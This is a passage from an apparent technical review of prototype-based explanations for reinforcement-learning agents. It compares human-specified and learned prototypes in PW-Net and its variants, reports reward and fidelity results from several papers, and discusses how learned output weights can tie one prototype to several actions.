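Names are even easier to add than pictures, and they can make learned prototypes sound human-specified. In *ProtoHedge*, Faloughi, Guo and Luk (2025) present an agent that trades to limit the losses from a financial option it has sold. They suggest that such an agent could explain a large defensive trade by its similarity to a prototype such as a "2008-style financial crisis". But an algorithm selects this model's prototypes, and nobody specified one for a crisis. The algorithm divides the market states into clusters and selects a medoid, a representative real data point, from each. This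 produces 100 prototypes in a simple simulated market and 500 in a more complex one.

ProtoHedge learns both its prototypes and the trade that belongs to each, whereas in PW-Net people fix the link between prototype and action. ProtoHedge gives each prototype a share of the decision, and the shares sum to 1. With two prototypes at squared distances of 0.1 and 4, the nearer one would get about 98% and the other about 2%. The agent's trade is the average of the learned trades, weighted by these shares.

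The crisis in the explanation is only an illustration. All the data came from simulations without sudden price jumps, and in the simpler market a state consists of the asset's price, the agent's holding and the time left on the option. No one could tell the 2008 crash from the 2020 crash using those three numbers. Faloughi and colleagues leave it to future work to train the model on historical data and check whether its prototypes match recognisable events.

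### What choosing by hand costs

Vamshi and Yang object that human-selected prototypes are costly to obtain, hard to scale and often inconsistent across environments, which makes explanations harder to reproduce. These objections matter more for some tasks than for others.

Specifying prototypes by hand takes little work when there are few actions. The driving agent and the power station need four prototypes each, which is far less work than marking body parts on thousands of bird photographs. Vamshi and Yang's automatic method needs about seven hours of computing to select its prototypes, or two with parallel processing, so it is not obviously more efficient for such tasks. Expertise can matter more than time. Almost anyone can pick out a left turn, but choosing a good "discharge" prototype requires some knowledge of when an operator should sell electricity.

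A stronger objection is the number of prototypes people would have to choose. Humanoid Standup has 17 continuous controls, so one prototype for each direction of each control would require 34 prototypes, each a list of numbers. Vamshi and Yang consider manual selection impractical there without special tools or expertise. For a ProtoPNet that classifies birds, people would have to choose 2,000 image patches. If the black box takes the same action for several reasons, people also need an example for each reason.

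Inconsistency between people's choices of prototypes is harder to judge. Vamshi and Yang kept the published PW-Net results for Car Racing and Pong instead of repeating the experiments, because they could not faithfully reproduce the human choice of prototypes. This suggests that the choices are inconsistent, but they did not measure how much they vary between people. Two competent operators of the battery could easily choose different "charge" prototypes. One might choose a sunny noon with an empty battery, and the other a night with very cheap electricity. Training would then produce different transformation networks, and possibly different explanations for the same action. Publishing the chosen states and weights would let others rerun a model exactly, but only repeating the selection with other people would show how much its explanations depend on who chose the prototypes.

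## Do models perform worse with learned prototypes than with human-specified ones?

In published comparisons, models with learned prototypes range from failing completely to performing slightly better than models with human-specified ones. Most comparisons involve PW-Net and its variants, in agents that drive, play games or manage energy. The experiments with the largest gaps changed the training method along with the prototypes. When researchers kept the rest of PW-Net unchanged and let an algorithm pick the examples, the agent drove as well as it did with examples chosen by humans.

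These studies measure reward and fidelity. Reward is the score an agent earns in its environment, for example for getting around a track quickly. Fidelity is how closely the wrapper's actions match the black box's. When actions are numbers, such as a steering angle, researchers report the mean squared error between the two models' actions, so lower is better. When the agent picks one of a few buttons, they report how often both models pick the same one.

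### Energy scheduling

Xiong and colleagues report the widest gap. They tested three kinds of prototypes in four versions of their solar power station. The reward is income from selling electricity minus the cost of buying, running and wearing out the equipment, though one version leaves out storage costs. The table gives the mean and standard error of five trials, each an average over 30 simulations.

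| Version of the station | Human-specified | Learned | k-means | Black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery and hydrogen | 7.43 ± 3.25 | −7,737.81 ± 1,627.94 | −98.36 ± 67.68 | 12.42 |
| Battery and hydrogen, no storage costs | 23.63 ± 1.01 | −6,979.15 ± 4,963.04 | 14.72 ± 3.46 | 24.44 |
| Battery only | 15.69 ± 0.78 | −5,054.70 ± 1,746.51 | 13.94 ± 0.72 | 14.70 |
| Hydrogen only | 7.48 ± 0.67 | −5,943.58 ± 3,174.58 | 9.38 ± 3.49 | 7.66 |

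K-means is a standard clustering algorithm. Here it divides the recorded states into as many clusters as there are human-specified prototypes, and the recorded state nearest the centre of each cluster becomes a prototype.

Xiong and colleagues conclude that prototypes designed with human experience outperform learned ones. But the controller with learned prototypes loses roughly 290 to 780 times what the black box earns, which suggests that it does not work at all. The choice of prototypes is unlikely to explain such large losses. K-means also picks its prototypes without human judgement, yet in the battery-only station it came within two points of the human design.

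The learned variant differs from the human-specified model in two ways. It learns its prototypes and then moves them onto real training examples, and it uses one transformation network for all prototypes instead of one for each. The k-means model learns its output weights, while the human-specified model has fixed ones. So no column shows the effect of changing only whether humans specified the prototypes.

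Sharing one transformation network can hurt performance by itself, because all the prototypes then lie in the same space. Suppose the station should both charge its battery and make hydrogen in a sunny hour with cheap electricity. Both scores must be high, so the state has to be close to both prototypes. If it lies at a distance of 0.3 from each, the two prototypes are at most 0.6 apart. In a later hour that exactly matches the "charge" prototype, the score for making hydrogen is then at least 1.33, even if the station should only charge. Learned output weights could subtract the excess, but Xiong and colleagues mention learned weights only for k-means. Separate transformation networks avoid this problem.

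In the hydrogen-only station, k-means prototypes scored higher than human-specified ones (9.38 against 7.48), but the standard error of the k-means score, 3.49, is larger than the difference. K-means also copied the black box much less closely, with a squared error of 8.44 against 0.13 for the human-specified prototypes, so it scored about as well as the black box while acting differently.

Human-specified prototypes also lowered performance. In the full station, the wrapper earned 7.43 and the black box 12.42, though five trials with a standard error of 3.25 leave the size of the loss uncertain. The scale of the rewards is also unclear. Elsewhere, Xiong and colleagues list the black box's rewards for the same four versions as 151.84, 182.88, 336.60 and −32.17, without explaining the difference. The hydrogen-only station loses money in that list but earns 7.66 in the comparison.

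### Learning the prototypes in Car Racing and Pong

Borzillo and colleagues show more clearly what goes wrong, because they tested several learned variants in the same environments. In Car Racing, the agent earns reward for driving around the track as fast as possible without leaving it. In Pong, it gains a point whenever it scores and loses one whenever its opponent scores. The researchers ran each model for 30 episodes with each of 15 random seeds.

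The PW-Net* variant was part of the original PW-Net project, whose code on Ecosyste.ms has separate scripts for PW-Net, PW-Net* and k-means. In Borzillo and colleagues' version, PW-Net* learns both the prototypes and the output weights, has a single transformation network, and runs the projection step once, after training. PW-Net** differs only in that it also projects during training, every two epochs (passes through the data) after the first ten. Their own model, Shared-PW-Net, follows the same projection schedule as PW-Net** and also learns which prototypes belong to which action.

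| Model | Car Racing reward | Car Racing squared error | Pong reward | Pong agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PW-Net (human-specified) | 218.57 ± 0.08 | 0.06 | 10.72 ± 0.26 | 88.9% |
| PW-Net* (learned) | 112.05 ± 0.30 | 343.80 | 8.85 ± 1.69 | 84.8% |
| PW-Net** (learned) | 111.97 ± 0.35 | 2.88 | 9.97 ± 0.84 | 81.7% |
| Shared-PW-Net (learned) | 219.35 ± 0.41 | 0.44 | 13.03 ± 0.74 | 88.1% |
| Black box | 218.41 ± 3.00 | – | 11.94 ± 0.16 | – |

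PW-Net* earned only about half of PW-Net's reward in Car Racing. The timing of the projection step made a large difference. PW-Net**, which projects during training, had a squared error of 2.88, compared with 343.80 for PW-Net*, though both had the same prototypes to learn and the same kind of network.

Late projection is so harmful here because a small shift in a prototype can change the similarity score a lot. For example, a state at a squared distance of 0.01 from a learned prototype has a score of about 4.61. If projection moves the prototype so that the squared distance becomes 0.1, the score drops to 2.40. In a classifier, the same class may well still have the highest total. In a driving agent, however, the weighted sum of the scores sets the action. With a weight of 1, the drop changes that sum by 2.2, while steering only ranges from −1 to 1. When projection happens during training,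 the transformation network and the weights can adjust to the prototype's new position.

But earlier projection did not improve the driving, since both variants scored about 112. An error of 2.88 is still large because it corresponds to a typical deviation of 1.7, nearly the whole range from full left to full right.

Shared-PW-Net also learns its prototypes and weights and uses a single transformation network, yet it scored 219.35, slightly more than PW-Net. So none of these three changes necessarily reduces the reward. Borzillo and colleagues attribute the recovery to two additions, the learned assignment of prototypes to actions and better starting positions for the prototypes. The prototypes start at the centres of clusters of states in which the black box performs an action more strongly than average.

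Borzillo and colleagues tested the starting position separately. With four prototypes, the model's reward was 219.20 when they started at the cluster centres and 211.48 when they started at random positions, with squared errors of 0.78 and 4.14. With six prototypes, two per action, the rewards were 219.35 and 219.05. A good starting position makes training more reliable, but even the worst random start scored almost 100 points more than PW-Net**, so most of the recovery must come from something else. It could be the learned assignment, or the functions Shared-PW-Net applies to its weighted sums, which keep steering between −1 and 1 and stop braking and acceleration from going below zero. Borzillo and colleagues' formula for PW-Net has no such functions, and they did not test the functions' effect separately.

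Learning the prototypes hurt performance less in Pong. PW-Net* scored about two points lower than PW-Net, and Shared-PW-Net scored more than two points higher. One likely reason is that the agent in Pong only picks the action with the highest total score, so moderate errors in these scores often don't change its choice. Borzillo and colleagues report the best of eight configurations of Shared-PW-Net, which favours their model, but all eight scored higher than the human-specified prototypes, with an average of about 12.5 and a low of 11.84.

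In Car Racing, Shared-PW-Net copied the black-box agent less closely than PW-Net did, with a squared error of 0.44 against 0.06. This matters mainly if people want to use the wrapper to understand that agent, and PW-Net is the better choice for that purpose here.

The results for PW-Net* also vary widely between papers. Vamshi and Yang report a Car Racing reward of −10.23, while Borzillo and colleagues report 112.05. That 122-point difference is larger than the 107-point difference between PW-Net* and PW-Net in Borzillo and colleagues' own experiment. In Pong the two papers nearly agree, at 8.64 and 8.85. Differences between the models, despite their shared name, may partly explain the Car Racing results. Vamshi and Yang describe a training loss with ProtoPNet's cluster and separation terms, which Borzillo and colleagues do not mention. Neither Car Racing result is a good measure of what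 learned prototypes in general can do.

### Changing only the examples

Vamshi and Yang come closest to testing the choice of examples alone. They keep PW-Net's separate transformation networks and hand-set weights, and have an algorithm pick the prototypes before the wrapper's training begins. The selection has four steps:

1. The black box runs in its environment, and the researchers label each encoded state with the action that dominates in it.
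2. A small network learns to turn these states into vectors of 50 numbers. Each action has a proxy, a learned vector that stands for it. Training pulls states with that action towards the proxy and pushes other states away.
3. At the same time, training preserves the local shape of the data.
4. The real state nearest to each proxy becomes the prototype for that action.

The third step assumes that the encoded states lie near a curved surface, or manifold, which is almost flat over short distances. For each state, the algorithm fits a flat three-dimensional patch to its neighbours. It then gives every pair of states a similarity s between 0 and 1 that falls slowly with distance along the patch and quickly with distance away from it. With settings that Vamshi and Yang used in their tests, a state one unit along the patch has a similarity of about 0.71, and a state one unit off it has a similarity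 of about 0.06. Training then minimises

sum over all pairs of (2 · (1 − s) − distance between the two new vectors)²

Two states with a similarity of 0.9 should therefore end up 0.2 apart, and two with a similarity of 0.1 should end up 1.8 apart.

| Environment | Automatic selection | PW-Net | Black box | Origin of PW-Net's prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Racing | 220.91 ± 0.85 | 220.72 ± 0.34 | 219.56 ± 0.85 | People |
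| Pong | 14.96 ± 0.45 | 10.72 ± 0.26 | 12.07 ± 0.39 | People |
| Bipedal Walker | 312.10 ± 0.17 | 308.27 ± 3.41 | 312.32 ± 0.21 | A rule |
| Lunar Lander | 218.01 ± 1.47 | 216.38 ± 1.69 | 214.75 ± 1.08 | A rule |
| Acrobot | −83.12 ± 2.39 | −84.67 ± 2.42 | −85.54 ± 3.37 | A rule |
| Humanoid Standup | 75,112.60 ± 840.25 | 74,980.37 ± 816.84 | 74,930.50 ± 837.61 | A rule |

Automatic selection has the higher average in all six environments, but outside Pong no difference is much larger than the reported errors. In Car Racing and Pong, the two methods differ in more than the selection of prototypes, contrary to what Vamshi and Yang write, because they reran the black boxes but not PW-Net. In the other four environments they reran PW-Net, but with class averages or idealised actions. So they never reran PW-Net with human-chosen prototypes under the same conditions as automatic selection.

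The Car Racing result is still informative. Across the two papers, PW-Net, Shared-PW-Net, automatic selection and the black boxes all score between 218 and 221, while PW-Net* loses 100 points or more. Differences in seeds or training data could easily account for a point or two, but they are unlikely to hide an effect close to that size.

In Pong, automatic selection beats human selection by more than four points, a large difference compared with the reported errors. But Borzillo and colleagues list the same PW-Net result, 10.72 ± 0.26, so both papers probably rely on one measurement from the original study. If so, the evidence that people choose worse prototypes for Pong comes from a single set of human choices. Choosing prototypes may also be unusually hard in Pong. Each prototype consists of four consecutive frames, and the six actions only move the paddle up or down, so it is not obvious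 which scene would best represent each action.

### Why typical examples can be poor prototypes

Automatically chosen prototypes do not always perform well. In Vamshi and Yang's comparison, prototypes from k-means scored −1.56 in Car Racing, −105.68 in Bipedal Walker and −423.41 in Lunar Lander. In Pong they scored −19.47, close to the worst possible result of −21. K-means chooses central, typical states, which may work badly because of PW-Net's formula.

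The similarity score is highest at the prototype and falls in every direction. If the transformation network is a single linear layer, as Borzillo and colleagues describe it, two states equally far from the prototype in opposite directions always get the same score. Suppose electricity prices run from 0 to 1, only the price matters, and the "charge" prototype is a typical charging state with a price of 0.3. Prices of 0.1 and 0.5 then both score 3.26, so the battery charges equally hard at both, although it should charge harder at the lower price. With a prototype like Xiong and colleagues', which has the lowest possible price, 0.1 scores 4.61 and 0.5 scores 1.61.

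A person looking for a clear example will tend to pick an extreme state, which this formula rewards. But an algorithm can also pick extreme states. Vamshi and Yang's training pushes each proxy away from states with other actions, which may favour clear cases over average ones. Their rule with idealised actions selects extreme cases directly.

No study has tested this explanation, and the Bipedal Walker results may count against it. Vamshi and Yang's paper leaves unclear whether its PW-Net prototypes for that task were class averages. If they were, the model using averages scored 308.27, while the one using cluster centres scored −105.68. With one cluster per action, the cluster centre is the class average, so such a large gap would suggest that the k-means model also differed in its weights or training. A more flexible transformation network could also learn to treat opposite sides of a prototype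 differently.

### Learned prototypes in other agents

Two other models show that agents can learn their prototypes with little loss in performance, though neither has a human-specified counterpart. *ProtoX* (Ragodos, Lin and colleagues, 2022), the older of the two, trained a model with learned prototypes and output weights to copy agents that play video games, using 30,000 recorded states and actions for each game and no information from inside the agent.

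ProtoX therefore needs an encoder of its own, which learns before the prototypes do. Training gives similar vectors to frames that are close in time and lead to the same action. It gives different vectors to frames in which the action differs or which are far apart in time. The encoder then stays fixed, and a further linear layer learns which situations call for the same action even though they look different. In Super Mario Bros., for instance, a hole and a green pipe are both reasons to jump. If A is the matrix of this layer and I the identity matrix, which changes nothing, the loss includes the penalty

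‖AᵀA − I‖²

The penalty is zero when the layer leaves all distances unchanged, so the layer can bring holes and pipes closer together but cannot freely override the encoder's measure of visual similarity.

| Game | ProtoX, all states | Ordinary network, all states | ProtoX, action changes | Ordinary network, action changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 95% | 95% | 84% | 80% |
| Seaquest | 96% | 98% | 87% | 99% |
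| Super Mario 1-1 | 93% | 99% | 94% | 97% |
| Super Mario 8-3 | 95% | 99% | 89% | 99% |

The percentages show how often each model picked the same action as the agent. The ordinary network learned from the same data without prototypes. On average, prototypes lowered agreement with the agent by three percentage points over all states. The last two columns include only moments when the agent switched to a new action. These are a harder test because consecutive frames look almost the same and repeating the previous action is always wrong.

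ProtoX's explanations were also fairly short. For the first Super Mario level, Ragodos and colleagues began with 350 prototypes, but the projection step moved many of them onto the same frames, and merging the duplicates left 17. The results measure only how well ProtoX copies an agent, not how many points it would earn by playing. They also come from games in which the agent picks one of a few actions, and learned prototypes did comparatively well on such games in PW-Net's experiments too.

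*This State Looks Like That*, from 2026, presents ProtoSAC, an agent that learns prototypes for continuous actions without copying a black box. It builds prototypes into Soft Actor-Critic, a standard trial-and-error learning algorithm, and learns them together with the task. Each prototype represents a group of similar states and has its own bell-shaped distribution of actions. The agent mixes these distributions, weighting each by how closely the current state resembles its prototype. ProtoSAC performed as well as ordinary Soft Actor-Critic on eight control tasks, from balancing a pendulum to landing a lunar module.

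The mixing also avoids a weakness of PW-Net's scores, which jump to about 11.5 for a perfect match. In a mixture, the average action lies between the prototypes' average actions, so a very close match cannot push it beyond the most extreme of them. Fidelity to a black box is no longer an issue, because the prototypes are part of the agent that acts.

### How much depends on who chooses?

In Car Racing, PW-Net* scores lower than PW-Net, by 107 points in one paper and 231 in the other. Almost none of this gap seems to come from who chose the prototypes. When an algorithm picks the examples but PW-Net's weights and separate transformation networks are kept, the score is 0.2 points higher than with human-chosen examples. Shared-PW-Net also learns everything that PW-Net* learns, yet it drives as well as PW-Net. The training method therefore accounts for nearly all of the gap, although the experiments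 do not show how much each part of it contributes.

The power station results can't be split this way. The learned variant probably fails for technical reasons, as PW-Net* does in Car Racing. K-means is a fairer comparison, and the human design earned 2 to 106 points more than k-means in three of the four versions. Some of that advantage could be real, since a person who knows when storage is profitable can specify a clear case that clustering would miss, but some could also come from the k-means model's learned weights.

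Researchers could settle much of this with one experiment that keeps the power station's four transformation networks and hand-set weights and changes only the four prototypical states. It would compare states chosen by several different people, by Vamshi and Yang's algorithm, and at random. The random states matter most, and none of the three PW-Net comparisons includes them. If they performed nearly as well as carefully chosen states, most of the performance would come from the transformation networks, and good performance would be no evidence that the prototypes mean what people think they mean.

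## Can learned weights tie one prototype to several behaviours?

Learned connections between prototypes and outputs can tie one prototype to several actions. In one published driving agent, training linked three of the six prototypes to two actions each. Xiong and colleagues set the power station's output weights by hand because, they write, learning them "could lead to each prototype corresponding to multiple undesirable actions".

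They did not test this argument. Their k-means model learned its weights, but it also had different prototypes, so its poor results do not show that sharing prototypes between actions was the cause. The argument also combines two claims, that a prototype will drive several actions and that those actions will be unwanted. The first can be true without the second, since a sharp-bend prototype could rightly make a car both steer and brake.

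The case for PW-Net's hand-set weights is more general. *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes* says in its abstract that human-friendly prototypes make the agent's reasoning clear. The code description on Ecosyste.ms adds that the prototypes and weights "together form an interpretable design". Neither passage explains what would go wrong if the weights were learned instead.

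PW-Net's lead author, Eoin Kenny, has since worked on a model that learns this part. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) describes CW-Net, a wrapper for a self-driving car's route planner. CW-Net scores named concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle", for each possible path, and a small learned network turns these scores into a reward. The car takes the path with the highest reward. In simulation, CW-Net's driving results differed from the original planner's by less than 1%.

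CW-Net's learned network has several layers, so no single weight links a concept to braking, and the effect of one concept can depend on the others. Kenny and colleagues compared the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" with the car's speed in road tests and found that the car tended to slow down when the score rose above 0.5. If CW-Net had used a table of weights, they could have read the direction of the effect from it.

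### How one prototype comes to drive two actions

Training adjusts a weight according to the prototype's score and the error in the action, whatever the prototype's picture shows. Suppose a wrapper learns by reducing the squared difference between its actions and those of the black box. For one recorded state, the gradient of the weight between prototype j and an action is

2 × (wrapper's action − black box's action) × s(j)

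Gradient descent moves the weight in the opposite direction. If the black box brakes at 0.5, the wrapper does not brake, and the "right-hand bend" prototype scores 2.40, the gradient is −2.4. Training therefore raises the weight between that prototype and braking. If the wrapper also steers too little in this state, training raises the prototype's weight for steering too. Over many bends, the weights might become:

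| Prototype | Brake | Steer right |
|---|---|---|
| Right-hand bend | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Obstacle ahead | 0.3 | 0 |

If the bend prototype scores 2.40 and the obstacle prototype 0.22, the car brakes at 0.2 × 2.40 + 0.3 × 0.22 = 0.55 and steers right at 0.3 × 2.40 = 0.72. "This looks like the right-hand bend" is the main reason for both actions, but nobody could guess the bend's two weights from its picture.

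The shared score also fixes the ratio between the prototype's effects, so whenever the prototype adds 0.3 to steering, it adds 0.2 to braking. In a gentle bend that needs steering but no braking, a score of 2.40 would still add 0.48 to the brake. Another prototype could cancel this, such as an "open road" with a score of 2.40 and a brake weight of −0.2. The explanation for not braking would then be that two resemblances cancel out, which is much less natural than "this bend is gentle".

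PW-Net avoids this because each action's total includes only that action's prototypes. If the same picture of a bend were a prototype for both steering and braking, each copy would have its own score, and the braking copy's transformation network could learn to separate sharp bends from gentle ones.

Shared weights send one prototype's score to several outputs. The same prototype can also be inconsistent, meaning that it responds to several unrelated visual features. That is a separate problem, which Nauta and colleagues designed PIP-Net to prevent.

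### Different weights, same output

Learned weights can also be arbitrary. Suppose that in the recorded data, every bend has a striped kerb, and the model has one prototype for the bend and one for the kerb. If their scores are always equal, any two weights that add up to 1 produce the same output:

| Weights for bend and kerb | Output if both score 2 | Output if bend scores 2, kerb 0.5 | What the weights suggest |
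|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | Only the bend matters |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 2 | 1.25 | Both matter equally |
| (3, −2) | 2 | 5 | The bend counts for the action, the kerb against it |

The three models behave identically on the recorded data and differ only when a bend appears without a full kerb. All three are faithful by construction, but the data don't favour any one row, so the weights are poor evidence of why the black box acts as it does. For example, a negative weight for the kerb does not show that a kerb makes the black box less likely to choose the action.

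The final weights can depend on their starting values. Because the two scores are equal, both weights have the same gradient, and ordinary gradient descent never changes the difference between them. If they start at (0, 0), they end at (0.5, 0.5). If they start at (1, −0.5), the values that ProtoPNet initially gives a prototype's own class and other classes, they end at (1.25, −0.25). The negative weight would then make the kerb look like evidence against the action, but only because of where that weight started.

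In practice, the projection step sometimes moves several prototypes onto the same training example, as it did in ProtoX, which copied agents playing video games. If these prototypes share a transformation network, their scores are equal for every input. Merging them and adding their weights keeps the output the same and removes the ambiguity. Similar but unequal scores are harder to deal with. If the bend scores 2.0 and the kerb 1.9, the three sets of weights give 2.0, 1.95 and 2.2, so the data favour one set only slightly.

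This limits an advantage that Li and colleagues see in learned weights. They argue that the strengths of the weights show which prototypes are most representative of which class. The weights show this if the prototypes' scores vary separately, but not if two prototypes' scores usually rise and fall together.

### Shared prototypes in a driving agent

Borzillo and colleagues published the links that Shared-PW-Net learned in Car Racing. Their example model has six prototypes and three slots for each action, and training assigns one prototype to each slot.

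| Action | Assigned prototypes | Borzillo and colleagues' reading |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | 4, 5, 6 | 4 and 5 show right, 6 shows left |
| Accelerating | 1, 3, 6 | Straight road, or no pronounced curves |
| Braking | 2, 4, 5 | The car is approaching a curve |

Prototypes 4 and 5 therefore serve both steering and braking, and prototype 6 serves both steering and accelerating. Borzillo and colleagues consider this sensible because a car should slow down for a curve and can accelerate where the road is nearly straight.

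Their reading is plausible, but they describe the same picture differently for each action. Prototype 6 represents "left" for steering and a road without pronounced curves for accelerating. Both descriptions fit a gentle left-hand bend, but a person told only that "this looks like prototype 6" cannot tell which of these features raised the score, or whether the car will mainly turn or mainly speed up.

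The model links both right-hand prototypes to braking and the only left-hand one to accelerating. Perhaps prototype 6 is a gentler bend, and prototype 2 covers sharp left-hand bends. Or the model may link left-hand bends with speed because of the tracks it was trained on. The pictures alone are not enough to tell, but testing the model on left-hand and right-hand bends of equal sharpness could settle the question.

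Some slots in this model had to share a prototype, because the researchers gave each of the three actions three slots but set the number of prototypes at six. A loss term discouraged assigning the same prototype to two slots of one action, but nothing discouraged assigning it to different actions. Training determined which prototypes were shared.

Their model with two slots per action had six prototypes for six slots, so each slot could have had its own. It scored 0.3 points more than the model in the table, a difference well within the reported errors. Forcing the model to share prototypes therefore had no noticeable effect on its driving.

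The assignments also leave out a layer of learned weights that Shared-PW-Net applies afterwards, which determines how strongly each score counts and in which direction. Steering needs weights of both signs, because positive values mean right and negative values mean left. Borzillo and colleagues describe this layer as fully connected, which normally means that every slot can affect every action. If so, a complete list of links between prototypes and actions could be longer than the table.

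### When sharing makes sense

ProtoPool shares prototypes because many visual features, such as red feathers, occur in several classes. If each prototype can belong to only one class, a model needs a separate red-feather prototype for every red species or must do without the feature.

Sharing a prototype between actions can also make an explanation more accurate. If an agent steers and brakes because it has detected a bend, one prototype with two weights shows the common cause, while two prototypes with separate scores would suggest two independent reasons. The black box also lets one feature affect several actions, because it multiplies each number in its encoded state by a weight for every action.

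The better test of a link is therefore whether a person would accept it. A person would accept a link between a sharp-bend prototype and braking. In Li and colleagues' model, training linked a prototype of a handwritten 2 strongly to the digits 7 and 8, which is harder to accept. The three digits share some strokes, but the prototype image does not show which of those strokes the model uses.

### Constraining learned weights

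Researchers can restrict the weights without setting all of them by hand. Each restriction removes some misleading solutions, but at a cost.

A sparsity penalty sums the absolute values of the weights. In the kerb example, the sum is 1 for (1, 0), 1 for (0.5, 0.5) and 5 for (3, −2), so the penalty rules out (3, −2) but does not distinguish between the other two. ProtoPNet penalises only a prototype's links to classes other than its own, so its penalty would favour (1, 0) if the kerb prototype belonged to another class.

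A sparsity penalty removes weak links more readily than strong ones. The bend prototype would keep its weights for both steering and braking if dropping either would raise the error more than it lowered the penalty. The penalty may also remove weak but genuine evidence along with the accidental links.

PIP-Net does not allow negative weights, which also rules out (3, −2) and prevents explanations in which two large resemblances cancel out. But the bend prototype could still drive two actions, because both of its weights are positive.

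With non-negative weights, a prototype can't count as evidence against an output, so an open road can't count against braking. These weights also don't work directly for actions with two directions, such as steering, because a weighted sum of positive scores can't produce the negative value that represents a left turn. Subtracting one direction's score from the other's, as in the battery example, avoids this problem.

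*Interpretable Image Recognition by Constructing Transparent Embedding Space* (2021) presents TesNet, an image classifier that ties its concept vectors to particular categories. It also makes the vectors within a category orthogonal (at right angles to one another) so that they represent different things. Tying every prototype to a single class prevents classes from sharing prototypes, but a feature that several classes share then needs a copy for each. A driving agent with nine slots would need nine prototypes instead of six, while a classifier for 200 bird species would need far more extra copies.

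**Orthogonal sets of prototypes.** Tucker and Shah (2022), in *Prototype Based Classification from Hierarchy to Fairness*, remove the output weights. Their model, the concept subspace network, has a separate set of prototypes for each question it answers and computes each answer's probability directly from the input's distances to those prototypes. If an answer has several prototypes, the model adds their probabilities. Removing the weights did not reduce accuracy in their tests. Tucker and Shah later worked on PW-Net.

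Two questions can still affect each other, because all the sets compare their prototypes with the same encoded input. Tucker and Shah therefore measure the angle between the sets. Each set defines a line, plane or higher-dimensional space through its prototypes. If Q₁ and Q₂ hold perpendicular unit vectors that span the two spaces, with m and n vectors respectively, the alignment is

a = (1/(m·n)) × sum over all pairs of (cosine of the angle between a vector in Q₁ and a vector in Q₂)²

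For two lines, alignment is 0 at a right angle, 0.5 at 45 degrees and 1 if they are parallel. Larger spaces have a lower maximum, so two identical planes reach only 0.5. Training can penalise alignment to separate two questions or reward it to connect them.

Suppose a driving model's encoder outputs two numbers. The steering prototypes are "straight" at (0, 0) and "right" at (2, 0), and the braking prototypes are "no brake" at (0, 0) and "brake" at (0, 2). For an input encoded at (0, 1.5), the probability of braking is 0.88. Moving the encoding to (1, 1.5) makes "right" more likely but leaves the probability of braking at 0.88. If the "brake" prototype were instead at (1.41, 1.41), 45 degrees from the line through the steering prototypes, the same move would raise the probability of braking from 0.56 to 0.96.

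Tucker and Shah used orthogonal sets of prototypes to predict people's income without relying on their sex. The model predicted income with 85% accuracy, matching the best of the four other fairness methods they tested. A simple classifier that tried to recover sex from the encoded data was right 67% of the time, no better than the baseline. Besides making the sets orthogonal, the researchers had to control how the data spread outside the spaces that the prototypes define, a step they describe as crucial.

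Orthogonality lets one answer change without the other, but the two can still be correlated in the data. If every sharp bend calls for braking, the encoder can still move the input towards both "right" and "brake" whenever a bend appears. With orthogonal sets, however, the model cannot represent a real connection as a single direction. For related questions, such as whether an animal is a bird and whether it is a toucan, Tucker and Shah encourage parallel sets instead. On a standard image collection, their model with parallel sets was more accurate than earlier methods, and its mistakes were less serious on average.

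### What hand-set weights rule out

Setting the weights by hand prevents unwanted links, but it can also forbid combinations that the black box uses. Suppose the power station's black box charges the battery less when it is also making hydrogen:

battery power = s(charge) − s(discharge) − 0.5 × s(make hydrogen)

With scores of 2.40, 0.22 and 1, the result is 1.68. Xiong and colleagues' hand-set weights do not allow a hydrogen term, so the same scores give 2.18. To match the black box, the transformation network would have to lower the "charge" score to 1.90 by increasing the squared distance from 0.1 to about 0.18. The wrapper would then act correctly, but its explanation would be that the state looks less like the "charge" prototype, because hydrogen's influence would have moved from a visible weight into the transformation network, where nobody can read it.

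Hand-set weights may therefore make explanations look simpler than the behaviour they explain, but it is unclear how often this happens. In Car Racing, PW-Net copied the black box very closely despite its fixed weights. At the power station, its squared error was 4.92 with both battery and hydrogen storage and 3.17 with the battery alone, so a missing link between the battery and the hydrogen equipment cannot explain most of the error.

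Limiting each prototype to a single control matters more when many controls must work together. With 34 prototypes for the 17 controls of Humanoid Standup, this limit would set 544 of the 578 weights to zero. Standing up requires coordinating the hips, knees and arms. The wrapper could still move them together by raising several scores at once, but a person would see up to 17 separate resemblances instead of one pose that explains the whole movement.

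Vamshi and Yang see the restriction partly as a benefit. They argue that the hand-set weights and the similarity scores keep PW-Net from completely mimicking the black box and bring its responses closer to human choices. This is a reasonable aim if the wrapper controls the agent and people want it to follow rules they have approved. But the restriction is a drawback if people want to know why the black box acts as it does, because any forbidden link could be one the black box relies on.

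As a compromise, people could decide which weights are zero, and training could set the size of the others. If the black box charges the battery at only 0.5 when the two scores differ by 2.18, learned weights of +0.23 and −0.23 would give that power without changing the scores. The "Charge" prototype could still only push towards charging, and a state that closely resembled it could keep a high score.

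## Does a prototype's picture show what the model responds to?

A prototype's output weights show how it affects the model's output, but people have to rely on its picture to understand why its score is high. In tests on image classifiers, the picture is often a poor guide. Changes to an image that are too small for people to notice can move a match from a bird's head to its stomach. The highlighted region can miss the pixels that matter to the score, and by one measure most of ProtoPNet's prototypes match different body parts in different photographs. One bird classifier kept nearly all of its accuracy after researchers replaced its bird prototypes with patches of cars.

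### Changes that people barely notice

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested whether ProtoPNet and people agree on which patches look alike. They started with a correctly classified photograph and one of its best-matching prototypes, for example a head that the model had matched to the bird's head. They then computed noise that lowered the prototype's score there and raised it elsewhere in the image, without changing any colour value by more than 8 steps out of 255. The photograph looked the same to people and the model still named the right species, but the head prototype now matched the bird's stomach.

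The researchers tested this on 200 photographs, using the five highest-scoring prototypes for each. At least one of the five moved in 99.5% of the photographs with one encoder and 93% with another. But someone has to compute such noise on purpose, with full access to the model, so these figures don't show how often ordinary photographs mislead people.

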